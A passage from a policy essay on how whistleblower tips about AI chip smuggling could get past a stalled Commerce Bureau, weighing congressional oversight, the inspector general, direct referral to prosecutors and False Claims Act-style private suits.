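ECRA requires the Bureau to report to Congress every year, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 report had appeared by the spring of 2026, according to Transport Topics. The 2025 report came out later, but Warren was still asking for the 2024 one in July. Even a report published on time would not reveal buried tips if it gave only totals. Congress would learn more from a confidential list of every credible tip, with its date, its current status and the name of any official who had paused or closed the case.

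Members of Congress can also demand information themselves. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a legal power to do so in a July press release from the committee's Democrats, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026). But one senator can't force a cabinet secretary to testify. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, needed either Warren's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, according to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026).

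Lutnick had agreed to testify about Nvidia and then backed out. Scott threatened to compel him and called Kessler as a witness, according to the Associated Press' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). Lutnick then agreed to appear on December 17. Lotz and Pantazi report that the day after he agreed, the committee authorized a subpoena in case he changed his mind again, with no audible opposition. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Teter had testified that he was able to help shape export rules before the Bureau issued them and had shared drafts with Chinese companies.

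This is effective oversight, but it took a scandal involving an alleged spy and the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable companies to prompt it. The scandal also prompted the November chip rule, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). A shipping clerk whose tip has gone unread for a year can't expect the same attention. The committee may press harder for a while after Democrats take control in January, but Congress's interest will always depend partly on who is in charge.

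#### The inspector general

An inspector general investigates a department from within and can demand its internal records. The Commerce Department's inspector general has already announced an evaluation of how the Bureau oversees advanced chips. Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the inspector general to extend the evaluation to Lutnick's conduct, including whether his ties to the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald influenced enforcement, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026).

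The inspector general's office could find out who stopped which cases and why, which no outsider can do. But it can't order the Bureau to reopen them, and the department can ignore its advice, as it has largely done with GAO's. The office's independence is also uncertain, because Duane Townsend, the official in charge, is only "performing the duties" of inspector general, and a president can remove even a permanent one. Sending the office a copy of every credible tip would at least make it harder for anyone to claim later that the tip had never arrived.

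#### Going directly to prosecutors

Going directly to the Justice Department has worked best so far. Its prosecutors don't need Commerce Secretary Lutnick's permission to bring charges. Commerce investigators reportedly went to the department when their own cases stalled, and the Megaspeed case led to an indictment there. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in smuggling cases, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

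The Justice Department usually needs the Bureau's engineers to determine whether the chips required a license, so an unwilling Bureau could still slow a case down. The attorney general and the commerce secretary also answer to the same president, so taking a tip to the Justice Department might not help if the White House wanted to protect a trade deal.

A whistleblower who reports to another agency instead of the Bureau could also lose her reward. The Senate bill does not cover cases brought by other agencies, and the House bill covers them only if the commerce secretary agrees. Congress could fix this by treating a tip to the FBI as a tip to the Bureau, and by requiring each to forward credible reports to the other. But the risk of a leak grows as more people receive a tip, so sources in China might reasonably want to limit who sees their names.

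#### Private suits

A law modeled on the False Claims Act could let whistleblowers sue for export penalties themselves. Maya could then take her employer to court even if the Bureau refused to act, which no other safeguard would allow.

The government would still have some control. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Justice Department can join a False Claims Act suit late and ask the judge to dismiss it over the whistleblower's objection. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that letting private people bring such suits was unconstitutional, though appeals courts had previously upheld the practice.

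Export cases would be harder for private lawyers than billing fraud cases. The evidence may be classified or in Malaysia, and a badly timed suit could expose an undercover investigation. Congress could reduce the risk of exposure by keeping suits secret at first and giving prosecutors time to take over, for example a year. Lawyers would mostly sue server makers and distributors that could pay a judgment. Few would spend years suing a front company in Johor that had no money, so the government would still have to pursue those companies.
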